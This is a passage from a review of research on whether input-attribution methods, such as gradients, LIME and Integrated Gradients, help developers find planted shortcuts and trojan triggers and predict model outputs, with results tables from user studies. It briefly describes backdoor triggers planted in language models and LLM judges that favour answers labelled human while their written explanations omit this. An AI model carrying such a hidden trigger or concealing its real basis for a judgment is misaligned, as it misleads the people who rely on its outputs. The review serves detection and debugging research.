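They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They trained some models on the mixed data and others on the original data, and tested them all on new texts that each contained a shortcut. The models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the labels right. Those trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance for two labels, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. On ordinary texts, the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer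 who looked only at the usual test score would not have noticed it.

Finally, they scored the attribution methods. If a shortcut has $k$ tokens and $D$ is the set of test texts, the precision of a method is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big|\,\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{shortcut}(x)\,\big|$$

which is the share of the shortcut tokens among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. A second measure, the mean rank, shows how far down the list one must read to find all of them.

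### Which methods found it

The table gives the precision on film reviews about 200 tokens long, so a random guess at a single-token shortcut would be right about once in 200 tries. The LSTM is the older type of network that Ding and Koehn also tested.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
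| Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The gradient norm, the simplest of the four, did best on BERT by a wide margin, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. Success on an easy shortcut also didn't reliably predict success on a harder one. Gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 on the same network and reviews. A precision of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the method always ranks one token at the top and misses the other. In the rating example, a developer would see the "3" shaded dark and have to guess the rest of the shortcut.

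Settings a developer might never look at mattered as much as the choice of method. Software has to reduce each token's gradient, a long list of numbers, to one score. For BERT on short film reviews with a single-token shortcut, precision was 0.99 using the norm of the list but about 0.4 using the mean, in which positive and negative numbers cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why another team had found such shortcuts in only 12% to 13% of cases.

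The precision of Integrated Gradients depended on its baseline. In the same test, it was 0.29 with the usual row of zeros, 0.71 with BERT's mask token and 0.79 with its padding token. But the padding token was unreliable, scoring 0.14 on ordered pairs. With the mask token, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.48. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped. With zeros as the baseline, Integrated Gradients took more computation than gradient times input but had the same precision on BERT in all nine tests.

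LIME's results depended on which token replaced the words it removed. On the token-in-context cue in short reviews, its precision was 0.88 with BERT's token for unknown words and 0.62 with the mask token, probably because the model had seen unknown words during fine-tuning but never the mask. Increasing the number of text variants from 100 to 1,000 raised LIME's precision on ordered pairs in long reviews from 0.44 to 0.70.

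These results show that attribution can locate a planted cue in text very reliably if the method and its settings suit the model. They come from one training run per model, on English text with two labels. The planted tokens were also conspicuous. A developer who sees "#0" at the top of a list knows at once that something is wrong, but may accept an ordinary word such as "eastwood" as a reasonable basis for the prediction.

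### Generative language models

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test on generative models, and it plants the decisive clue in the prompt instead of the training data. Each prompt contains 10, 50 or 100 worked examples. All but one fit two rules, and the decisive example fits only one. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the string, but an example that turns "vvv" into "vvvvv" rules out doubling. The model then has to continue from "i", and the right answer is "iii". Each example's attribution score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and an attribution method passes if the decisive example gets the highest score, or one of the two highest.

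Ye and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For every method except Integrated Gradients, they used a contrastive target, the probability of the right answer minus that of the answer under the wrong rule. Ablation did best overall. They give this result little weight because they had designed the task so that solving it required the decisive example. An ordinary prompt can contain redundant examples, which ablation misses.

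Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm often beat Integrated Gradients, as it had on BERT. But no method worked consistently across tasks and models. Some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt, such as the number paired with the letter "g". The gradient methods generally did worse on larger models, whereas asking the model which example had been most informative worked better.

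The task resembles the restaurant story, in which one of three worked examples misled the model. However, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models until they could do the tasks and kept only the correct answers. They therefore tested whether attribution explains correct answers, while developers usually need it to explain mistakes.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full Bastings protocol on a current generative model, though two publications from 2026 come close to a planted-cue test. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a model with the planted trigger word "entirely". When that word is added to a sentence, the highest attribution score moves from "brilliant" to "entirely". *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a generative model with a planted trigger for French output, but scores the model's internal features rather than the words of the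 prompt. Repeating the Bastings protocol on a generative model would require an extra decision about which output to explain, because, as Nguyen points out, such a model has no single output.

### Planted bugs in image classifiers

Most tests that present people with planted bugs use images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and compared the heatmaps.

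One bug was a spurious background. The researchers pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and empty forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps highlighted these backgrounds. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a reference map of the background, on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. This reference favoured the methods because the researchers had weighted it by each method's own heatmap for the empty background. Against a plain outline of the background, the two methods with the highest scores fell to 0.06 and 0.08, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

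The heatmaps were less useful for the other bugs. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's heatmap with the heatmap from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer could hardly have picked out the wrong labels by eye. Resetting some of the network's weights left several methods' heatmaps nearly unchanged, much as in the randomisation checks. For the last bug, they fed a network pictures of a kind it had never seen, such as clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. For many methods, the heatmaps looked like those of a network trained on clothing, although the pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

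They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods. Each tester rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
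| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are medians. Testers firmly rejected the model with wrong training labels, overwhelmingly because it predicted the wrong breeds. The same happened with the reset weights and the unfamiliar pictures, so testers would presumably have done as well without a heatmap.

With the spurious background, by contrast, most testers said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected, so they did use the attributions. But opinions varied widely, and some still recommended the model. Testers in this study relied on the labels when these were visibly wrong, and were unsure how to interpret the heatmap when they had to rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues add that most people know something about dogs, and that testers without such knowledge might rely less on the labels.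 Because every tester saw a heatmap, the study cannot measure the uplift from having one.

### Sixteen methods and a blank map

A trojan is a bug that someone implants so that a certain trigger produces a certain wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues implanted several trojans in image classifiers. One network, for example, labelled a picture "bullfrog" 96% of the time when a small smiley face appeared anywhere in it. They then tested 16 attribution methods on 100 pictures that contained the trigger, an advantage few developers have, and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the trigger's location.

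The baseline was an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any information from the network. Only occlusion, a form of ablation that covers one area of the picture at a time, beat it consistently. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small cues, very large cues and sets of cues.

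Casper also scored the methods by the average difference between the heatmap and a mask with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. By this measure, all methods except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank map of zeros. A heatmap can do worse than the blank map even when the trigger is easy to see in it. The trigger covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, or about 8%, so the blank map has an average error of 0.08. A heatmap that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a faint 0.1 has an average error of 0.09.

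Casper acknowledged that a heatmap can be informative even if it doesn't match the trigger exactly. He also argued that a blank map is a weak baseline, because a map with a single correct pixel and zeros elsewhere would beat it. The comparison with the edge detector is fairer, since correlation does not penalize a faint, even background. Most methods still did poorly on that measure.

According to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), the preprint of this work, trojans create an unusually strong link between trigger and output, so they may be much easier to find than real bugs. But the benchmark covers few triggers, and the preprint leaves open whether failing it is strong evidence against a tool. The results also don't transfer directly to text. A picture has tens of thousands of pixels and many outlines that a gradient method can highlight instead of the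 trigger, whereas on BERT the gradient norm identified the planted tokens in Bastings's tests nearly every time.

### When nobody knows the cue

In all these tests the attribution method worked on inputs that contained the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens if the developer doesn't know what to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, but doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

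They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and added a cue to one class, either a visible tag, a striped pattern or a slightly blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had the cue in training. They classed a network as spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and as clean if it switched less than 10%. They then compared heatmaps on the same similarity scale as before. The table shows the results for the tag across the three tasks.

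| Comparison | Pictures | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's heatmap and the tag's location | with tag | 0.47 to 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| Spurious network's heatmap and clean network's heatmap | without tag | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Clean network's heatmap and the tag's location | with tag | 0.41 to 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.81 |

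The top row covers the known cue. The heatmap tends to highlight the tag if it is in the picture and the network relies on it. None of the methods did this reliably for the blurred background.

The bottom row measures false alarms, where heatmaps highlighted the tag even though the clean networks did not use it. For dogs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 on the network that relied on the tag and 0.77 on the one that did not. A developer who saw either heatmap would have concluded that the network relied on the tag, which would have been wrong for the clean network.

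The middle row, on missed cues, is harder to interpret. High similarity between heatmaps would mean that the defective network looks normal on ordinary pictures, as it did with guided backpropagation. For the other three methods the similarity was weak by the paper's own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the methods do not reveal the cue. A difference between two heatmaps is of little use to a developer who has only one network, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

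This limit matters because a missing cue can cause the error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch researchers had added to the pictures. When the patch was missing, the network mistook many sheep for cows. A standard heatmap of such a mistake highlighted the sheep, because the patch was not there to highlight. The same could happen with text. If a support model escalates only complaints that contain the word "urgent", the complaints it wrongly ignores have no faulty word to highlight.

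Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some participants learned in advance which spurious cues to expect. Unlike the 2020 study, this one had a control group that saw only predictions. Other groups saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, influential training examples, or the results of a concept test, which measures how much the output depends on a named concept such as "tag". Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model, and the ratings reported here are medians.

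| Explanation | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without an explanation, people tended to recommend the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 4. With a heatmap the median was 3, and the difference was statistically significant among people who didn't know about the cue. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a rating that neutral wouldn't stop a defective model from being used in a hospital. Telling people about the cue did not lower the median further. Only the group that had the concept test and knew about the cue in advance rejected the model.

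### A detector that reads heatmaps

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* seems to contradict this. In that paper, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human reader with a detector network. For each of three cues (a square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They produced heatmaps with Integrated Gradients and, using 70 classifiers from each group, trained the detector to tell which group a heatmap came from. The score is the detector's accuracy on heatmaps from the remaining 60 classifiers, where 0.5 is chance.

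The detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on simple flat shapes and 99% to 100% of the time on pictures of coloured three-dimensional shapes. It reached the higher accuracy even on pictures without the cue from unaffected classes, where people could see nothing unusual in the heatmap.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scale. They built an ideal explainer, which highlights the stripe exactly when it should, and a useless one, which produces noise. On the measure for known cues, the ideal explainer scored 1.00 and the useless one scored 0.97. Their own measure separated the two clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51. Raw similarity figures from Adebayo's study therefore deserve some caution, though its user study does not depend on them.

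The two results are compatible because Cardozo and colleagues tested whether a heatmap contains any trace of the cue, while Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a person would notice it. The detector had also been trained on 140 classifiers, labelled by whether they relied on that cue. A developer who didn't already suspect the cue couldn't build such a training set. The detector's results suggest that better software might get more out of heatmaps than people do, but so far the evidence comes from toy pictures, and training 200 language models for each possible cue is infeasible.

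### Confirming a suspicion and finding one

Adebayo and colleagues recommend that a developer who already suspects a cue compute the heatmap on inputs that contain it, with the associated class as the target. But the false alarms show that even this can mislead. A more direct test is to add the cue and watch the predictions, which is how the researchers established which networks relied on it. A developer can do the same with a counterfactual edit and skip the heatmap.

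*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) applied this test to language models that compare two answers to a question. The researchers labelled the answers in the prompt as the work of, for example, a person, a language model or an unknown source, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as machine-written, and ranked those from unknown sources last. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the labels. The researchers found this preference without attribution scores, but they first had to think of testing the labels.

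Attribution could be more valuable at this earlier stage, since a heatmap can draw attention to a word that nobody had thought about. That is how LIME exposed "Posting" in the messages about religion. The chance of such a discovery depends on how common the cue is. If it occurs in a share $q$ of inputs and a developer looks at $n$ heatmaps, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

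"Posting" was in 22% of the messages, so a developer who looked at ten heatmaps would have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. Casper and colleagues put each patch trigger in one of every 3,000 training pictures. At that rate, a developer who looked at 100 heatmaps would have only about a 3% chance of seeing a given trigger, and would still have to recognise it as a fault.

SpRAy, a method described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), automatically sorts large numbers of heatmaps into clusters, so that a person can look at a few typical model strategies instead of thousands of pictures. A rare cue can then show up as its own small cluster, but only if the data contain it. Feature synthesis doesn't need the cue to be in the data, because it generates new inputs that provoke a suspicious output. In Casper's benchmark it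 helped people somewhat, but no single method let them pick the right trigger from eight options more than half of the time.

Recent tools for text look for suspects in the data and leave attribution out. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns that have nothing to do with the task. Each proposal comes with a small piece of code that checks whether a text has the pattern, and another language model later writes counterfactual edits to test whether the classifier depends on it. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) does something similar for a language model that predicts whether immune receptors bind to a target, using reports from five biology programs. Simple word statistics show which program's report gives away the answer. The auditors then blank out the suspicious values, run the same model again and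 measure the loss of accuracy:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{redacted}}$$

To test whether a model relied on a planted shortcut, researchers blank out the shortcut and, as a control, separately blank out unrelated values. If accuracy drops sharply without the shortcut but holds steady without the unrelated values, they conclude that the model relied on the shortcut.

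## Experiments on people predicting what a model will do

A simulation test measures whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Suppose a developer has studied heatmaps for 16 film reviews that a classifier labelled positive or negative. If the heatmaps taught the developer something about the classifier, the developer should be better at guessing how it will label a new review. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two versions of this test. In a forward test, people study inputs, outputs and explanations, then predict the model's output on new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the model's output on an altered version of that input.

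The counterfactual test is closer to debugging, because a developer who might reword a line in a prompt also wants to know how the change will affect the output.

### Passing the test without understanding the model

People can do well in a simulation test without having learned anything about the model, because the explanation may reveal the answer. LIME normally comes with the predicted probability, so anyone who sees it for the test input can read off the prediction. A heatmap alone can also reveal the prediction. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes a hypothetical bird detector whose heatmap always covers the upper half of the picture if it has detected a bird and the lower half if it has not. People would soon predict its output perfectly without knowing how it recognises birds. To prevent this, researchers can withhold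 explanations for the test inputs.

People may also ignore the model and do the task themselves. If $r$ is the share of test inputs that the model gets right, a person's simulation accuracy is

$$s = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

where $a$ is the person's accuracy when the model is right and $b$ their accuracy when it is wrong. With two labels, someone who always gives the true label has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and so scores $r$. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that is 90% without a thought about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces this strategy to 50%. They also required a prediction for every input, because otherwise a method that explains only a few easy cases would look good.

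*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard a high score is to interpret without these precautions. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics predicted how BERT had labelled film reviews while looking at an explanation for each review. With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, they were right 91% of the time overall and 74% of the time on reviews that BERT had misjudged. Someone who always gave the true label would have got all the misjudged reviews wrong, so the heatmaps probably disclosed much of the answer. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it is unknown how much the heatmaps improved people's predictions.

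### Five methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and together they made 2,166 usable predictions about two small neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews with 81% accuracy. The other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83% accuracy.

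Besides LIME, the study covered three methods that are not strictly input attribution. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence nearly always leads to a positive prediction. The prototype method shows the most similar known example, with scores for the words that make it similar. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that flips the prediction. A composite explanation combined all four.

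All participants first made predictions without explanations. They then saw explanations and predicted the same items again, so each person served as their own control. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals, for both kinds of test combined.

| Explanation | Text (62.7% before) | Tables (70.7% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
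| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on tables gave a clear gain. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, the only clear gain came from the prototype method, which improved counterfactual prediction by 9.5 ± 8.6 points. That makes two significant results among twenty estimates, and chance alone would produce about one. Another reason to be cautious about LIME's gain is that the composite explanation, which included LIME, did not help on tables. But the intervals are so wide that LIME might have raised accuracy on text by ten points without the study detecting it.

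A plausible reason for the difference between tables and text, if it is real, is that the rows of the table have more in common than the texts do. Every row has the same few columns, such as age and education, so what someone learns from one row applies to the next. Two film reviews may share almost no important words.

In one item, the model had judged the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. LIME attributed the prediction mostly to "funny" and "moment". The altered version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so the scores suggested that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. Five of six answers were correct after readers saw LIME or the prototype explanation, up from three of six.

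Another review praised "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the model's prediction changed from positive to negative. LIME had given weights to five words in the original, including the three that were changed, but each weight was below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. Weights that small gave people little reason to expect the prediction to change, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct after people had seen an explanation. The scores did not show that this edit would change the output, which is the kind of information a developer most needs from them.

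Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system made its decision. LIME got the highest average rating on text, 4.8, although it had raised prediction accuracy there by only one percentage point. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct prediction of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tables. There may be a weak link between ratings and accuracy, but a developer's impression that a heatmap helped is poor evidence that it did.

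### Choosing GPT-2's next word

Language models' predictions are harder to explain because the models choose among tens of thousands of tokens. For example, GPT-2 predicts "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". An ordinary attribution mostly highlights "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying". A contrastive attribution, which scores how much each input word favours "barking" over "crying", highlights "dog". Yin and Neubig (2022) tested whether contrastive attributions help people predict GPT-2's choices in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*.

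Ten graduate students in machine learning each judged 400 sentences. They saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, such as "herself" and "himself", and picked the one to which they thought GPT-2 had given the higher probability. This was the correct word in half of the sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions over all 4,000 judgements.

| Scores shown | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
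|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| Ablation | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| Ablation, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 |

People were more accurate with each of the four kinds of score than with no scores, by 1.7 to 4.2 points. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and word pairs, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with contrastive scores than with ordinary ones (p = 0.05). Yin and Neubig did not report a test of either kind against no explanation. If each condition had 800 independent judgements, the largest gain would be 4.2 ± 4.7 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the judgements were not independent. People made them in only 100 blocks, each with 40 sentences in a row that used the same word pair and the same kind of score.

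Unlike Hase and Bansal, Yin and Neubig showed people the scores for the sentence they had to judge. The sign of a contrastive score can reveal the model's output, although Yin and Neubig argue that a heatmap does not easily do so. If a sentence is about Katherine and her name is coloured as favouring the model's choice, the model almost certainly chose "herself", and if her name is coloured as opposing it, "himself". Part of the small gain may therefore come from people working out the output from the colours, which would not help a developer, who can already see it.

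People found the contrastive scores useful in about 64% of cases. With contrastive ablation, they predicted correctly 71% of the time when they found the scores useful and 54% when they did not. Ratings seem to have matched accuracy better here than in Hase and Bansal's study, but people may have called the scores useful when the sentence was easy.

### Editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, thought that predicting a model's output was too hard a test, because someone may learn a few of the factors that influence a model without being able to say how they combine in a particular case. The researchers therefore also asked people to change the model's output.

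Arora and colleagues recruited 173 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and divided them into seven groups of about 25. The models in the study had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get this right about 60% of the time, so they bring few firm opinions of their own. A logistic regression, which adds up one fixed weight per word, got 88% right, and a BERT classifier got 90%.

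For each review, participants first guessed the model's verdict. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in that verdict or reversed it. They could reword the review but not change the experience it described, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add a false claim that the staff were rude. The model updated its prediction after every edit. Participants in the explanation groups also saw highlights, which changed as they typed, on 20 training reviews but not on the 10 test reviews mixed in among them. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review.

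The control groups never saw highlights. For BERT, one group saw LIME scores and another saw Integrated Gradients scores. A third saw words highlighted according to the weights of a simple linear model, which Arora and colleagues had trained on 13,700 further reviews to imitate BERT. The linear model agreed with BERT 88% of the time. A fourth group saw the same highlights as the third, plus a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict. The table gives percentages with 95% intervals.

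| Model and explanation | Verdict guessed correctly | Verdict flipped, highlights visible | Verdict flipped, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1 (50–57) | 8.2 (5–12) | 15.0 (11–19) |
| Logistic regression, its own weights | 54.5 (51–58) | 36.7 (25–49) | 16.0 (11–22) |
| BERT, none | 57.1 (54–61) | 15.0 (12–19) | 12.4 (8–18) |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 (53–60) | 14.4 (11–20) | 7.7 (4–11) |
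| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6 (54–60) | 23.6 (19–28) | 13.6 (8–19) |
| BERT, imitator's weights | 60.5 (57–64) | 32.2 (27–37) | 21.3 (16–27) |
| BERT, imitator's weights and word list | 55.7 (51–60) | 40.6 (32–50) | 31.6 (23–41) |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, not even for the logistic regression, whose weights describe it exactly. People can lower such a model's confidence by removing one word with a large weight, but to guess its verdict they have to add up the weights of every word in the review. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight.

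People who had seen the logistic regression's weights did edit test reviews more effectively, lowering the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the control group did, but they did not flip its verdict more often. The evidence for this gain is borderline. The paper's text reports it as significant at the 5% level, but the table gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 and marks it as significant only at the 10% level.

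For BERT, the word list made the largest difference. Compared with the control group, it increased the share of test reviews flipped by 18.7 points (10.8 to 26.6) and the drop in confidence by 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9). For the imitator's weights without the list, the estimates were 7.3 points (−0.8 to 15.4) and 5.0 points (−0.7 to 10.7). Neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients helped on test reviews. LIME's estimate for flipped reviews was −4.4 points (−12.5 to 3.7).

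But developers can keep the heatmap open while they edit, so the training reviews resemble their work more closely. On those reviews, Integrated Gradients raised the share flipped by 8.8 percentage points (0.6 to 16.9), from about three in twenty to nearly five in twenty. The control group could also edit freely and see each new prediction, so this is the best sign in any of these experiments that ordinary attribution scores help people change what a text model does. However, the classifier was old, and the task was closer to tricking a model than to repairing it, since flipping a correct prediction counted as a success.

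### Why a word list might help more than heatmaps

A heatmap explains one prediction, so researchers call its scores local. A global explanation, such as the list of words, describes the model's behaviour across many inputs. Arora and colleagues did not test why global explanations worked better, but their data are consistent with several possible reasons.

Local scores may not carry over to another review. BERT's response to a word depends on the words around it, so "family" might count towards "fake" in one review and hardly matter in the next. Someone who has seen 20 heatmaps has to work out which patterns are general. In the linear imitator, a word has the same weight everywhere:

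$$g(x) = b + \sum_v w_v\, n_v(x)$$

where $n_v(x)$ measures how much the word $v$ features in the review. Each time a word reappears, its colour confirms what the reader learned before. This would explain why Integrated Gradients helped while the highlights were visible and stopped helping when they were gone.

A heatmap also covers only words already in the text. It can suggest what to delete, but adding a word that the model associates with genuine reviews may be an easier way to change a "fake" verdict to "genuine". The list supplied such words. On test reviews, 18% of participants' insertions contained a word from the list, although they could no longer see it.

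Forgetting does not explain LIME's results, because LIME did not help even when people could see the highlights. People did follow them. Two thirds of their first substitutions were among the fifth of words that LIME had highlighted most, a larger share than for any other method. But editing these words reduced BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the imitator. LIME's highlights seem to have been unfaithful to the model, directing people to the wrong words.

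For someone debugging a prompt, this suggests looking for patterns across many failures before studying the heatmap of a single failure. However, a linear imitator suits a classifier with two labels and a recurring vocabulary, and it has no obvious equivalent for a language model that writes a page of text.

### A map designed to show the answer

If unfaithful scores were the only obstacle, people should do well with a map that points straight to the answer. Im and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with people who had experience in machine learning. They compared two common methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM (which marks broad regions of a picture), with a synthetic map called an oracle. The oracle followed simple rules, so that most test pictures with the same correct answer had the same pattern of highlighting.

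In the first task, participants chose the better of two models for detecting trains and buses. One model was trained on correct labels, and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks labelled as trains and buses, so it was in effect a car detector. In the second task, participants saw a picture and a model's prediction, and said whether the prediction would change if someone blurred part of the picture. In both tasks, they first studied 32 examples. Some groups saw maps only for these examples, while others also saw maps during the test. The table gives accuracy in percent with 95% intervals.

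| Map | Choosing a model, map in study phase only | Choosing a model, map throughout | Effect of blurring, map in study phase only | Effect of blurring, map throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 ± 9.1 | 48.9 ± 10.4 | 65.3 ± 12.3 | 63.3 ± 11.2 |
| GradCAM | 68.6 ± 8.9 | 66.7 ± 9.8 | 63.1 ± 10.4 | 58.3 ± 11.5 |
| Oracle | 72.2 ± 9.3 | 75.6 ± 8.9 | 54.2 ± 11.6 | 68.1 ± 10.8 |

Without a map, accuracy was 67.8 ± 9.7 for choosing a model and 56.9 ± 11.5 for predicting the effect of blurring. None of the maps, including the oracle, significantly improved accuracy. People who had SmoothGrad throughout the first task did 19 points worse than people without a map. This difference had the smallest p-value, 0.010, which just missed the threshold of 0.0083 that Im and colleagues had set to allow for multiple comparisons.

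When participants described the models in the first task, 42% of those with the oracle mentioned that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 17% of those without a map. This was the most important fact about the models, but the oracle group did not choose significantly better. In the second task, if a model had found no train or bus, blurring the picture did not change its output. Of the people without a map, 83% described this pattern, but only 33% of those with the oracle and 13% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM did. The maps seem to have drawn attention to single pictures and away from the pattern. Participants also interpreted the oracle in widely different ways, and misreading highlights is a separate problem.

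These results suggest that better faithfulness alone may not make heatmaps useful, since people can fail to use a map that almost contains the answer. They do not show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the oracle was not a faithful map of anything the model computed. The study was also very small, as its percentages suggest about six people per condition. Based on the published intervals, the always-visible oracle had an estimated effect of about 8 ± 13 points for choosing a model and 11 ± 16 points for blurring, so a large benefit remains possible.

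### Language models in place of readers

The models in these experiments are old. BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, and neither can follow a page of instructions like the models developers debug today. Experiments that test attribution scores with people have not moved on to newer models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, for example, studies newer models but has another language model make the predictions. A related paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), recruited 28 volunteers but studies explanations that models write about themselves.

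In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters would answer questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini received the passage, one question with the model's answer, and a second question whose answer it had to predict. In a second round, it also received an explanation of the first answer. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, the share of exactly correct predictions changed from the first round to the second as follows, in percentage points.

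| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Whole sentences helped people predict the model's behaviour a good deal, but single tokens did not help, even though they had the highest scores. This is a reason for tools to sum scores over sentences, as some already do. When Hong and Roth had another language model rewrite the evidence in smoother prose, the gain shrank to about 2 points.

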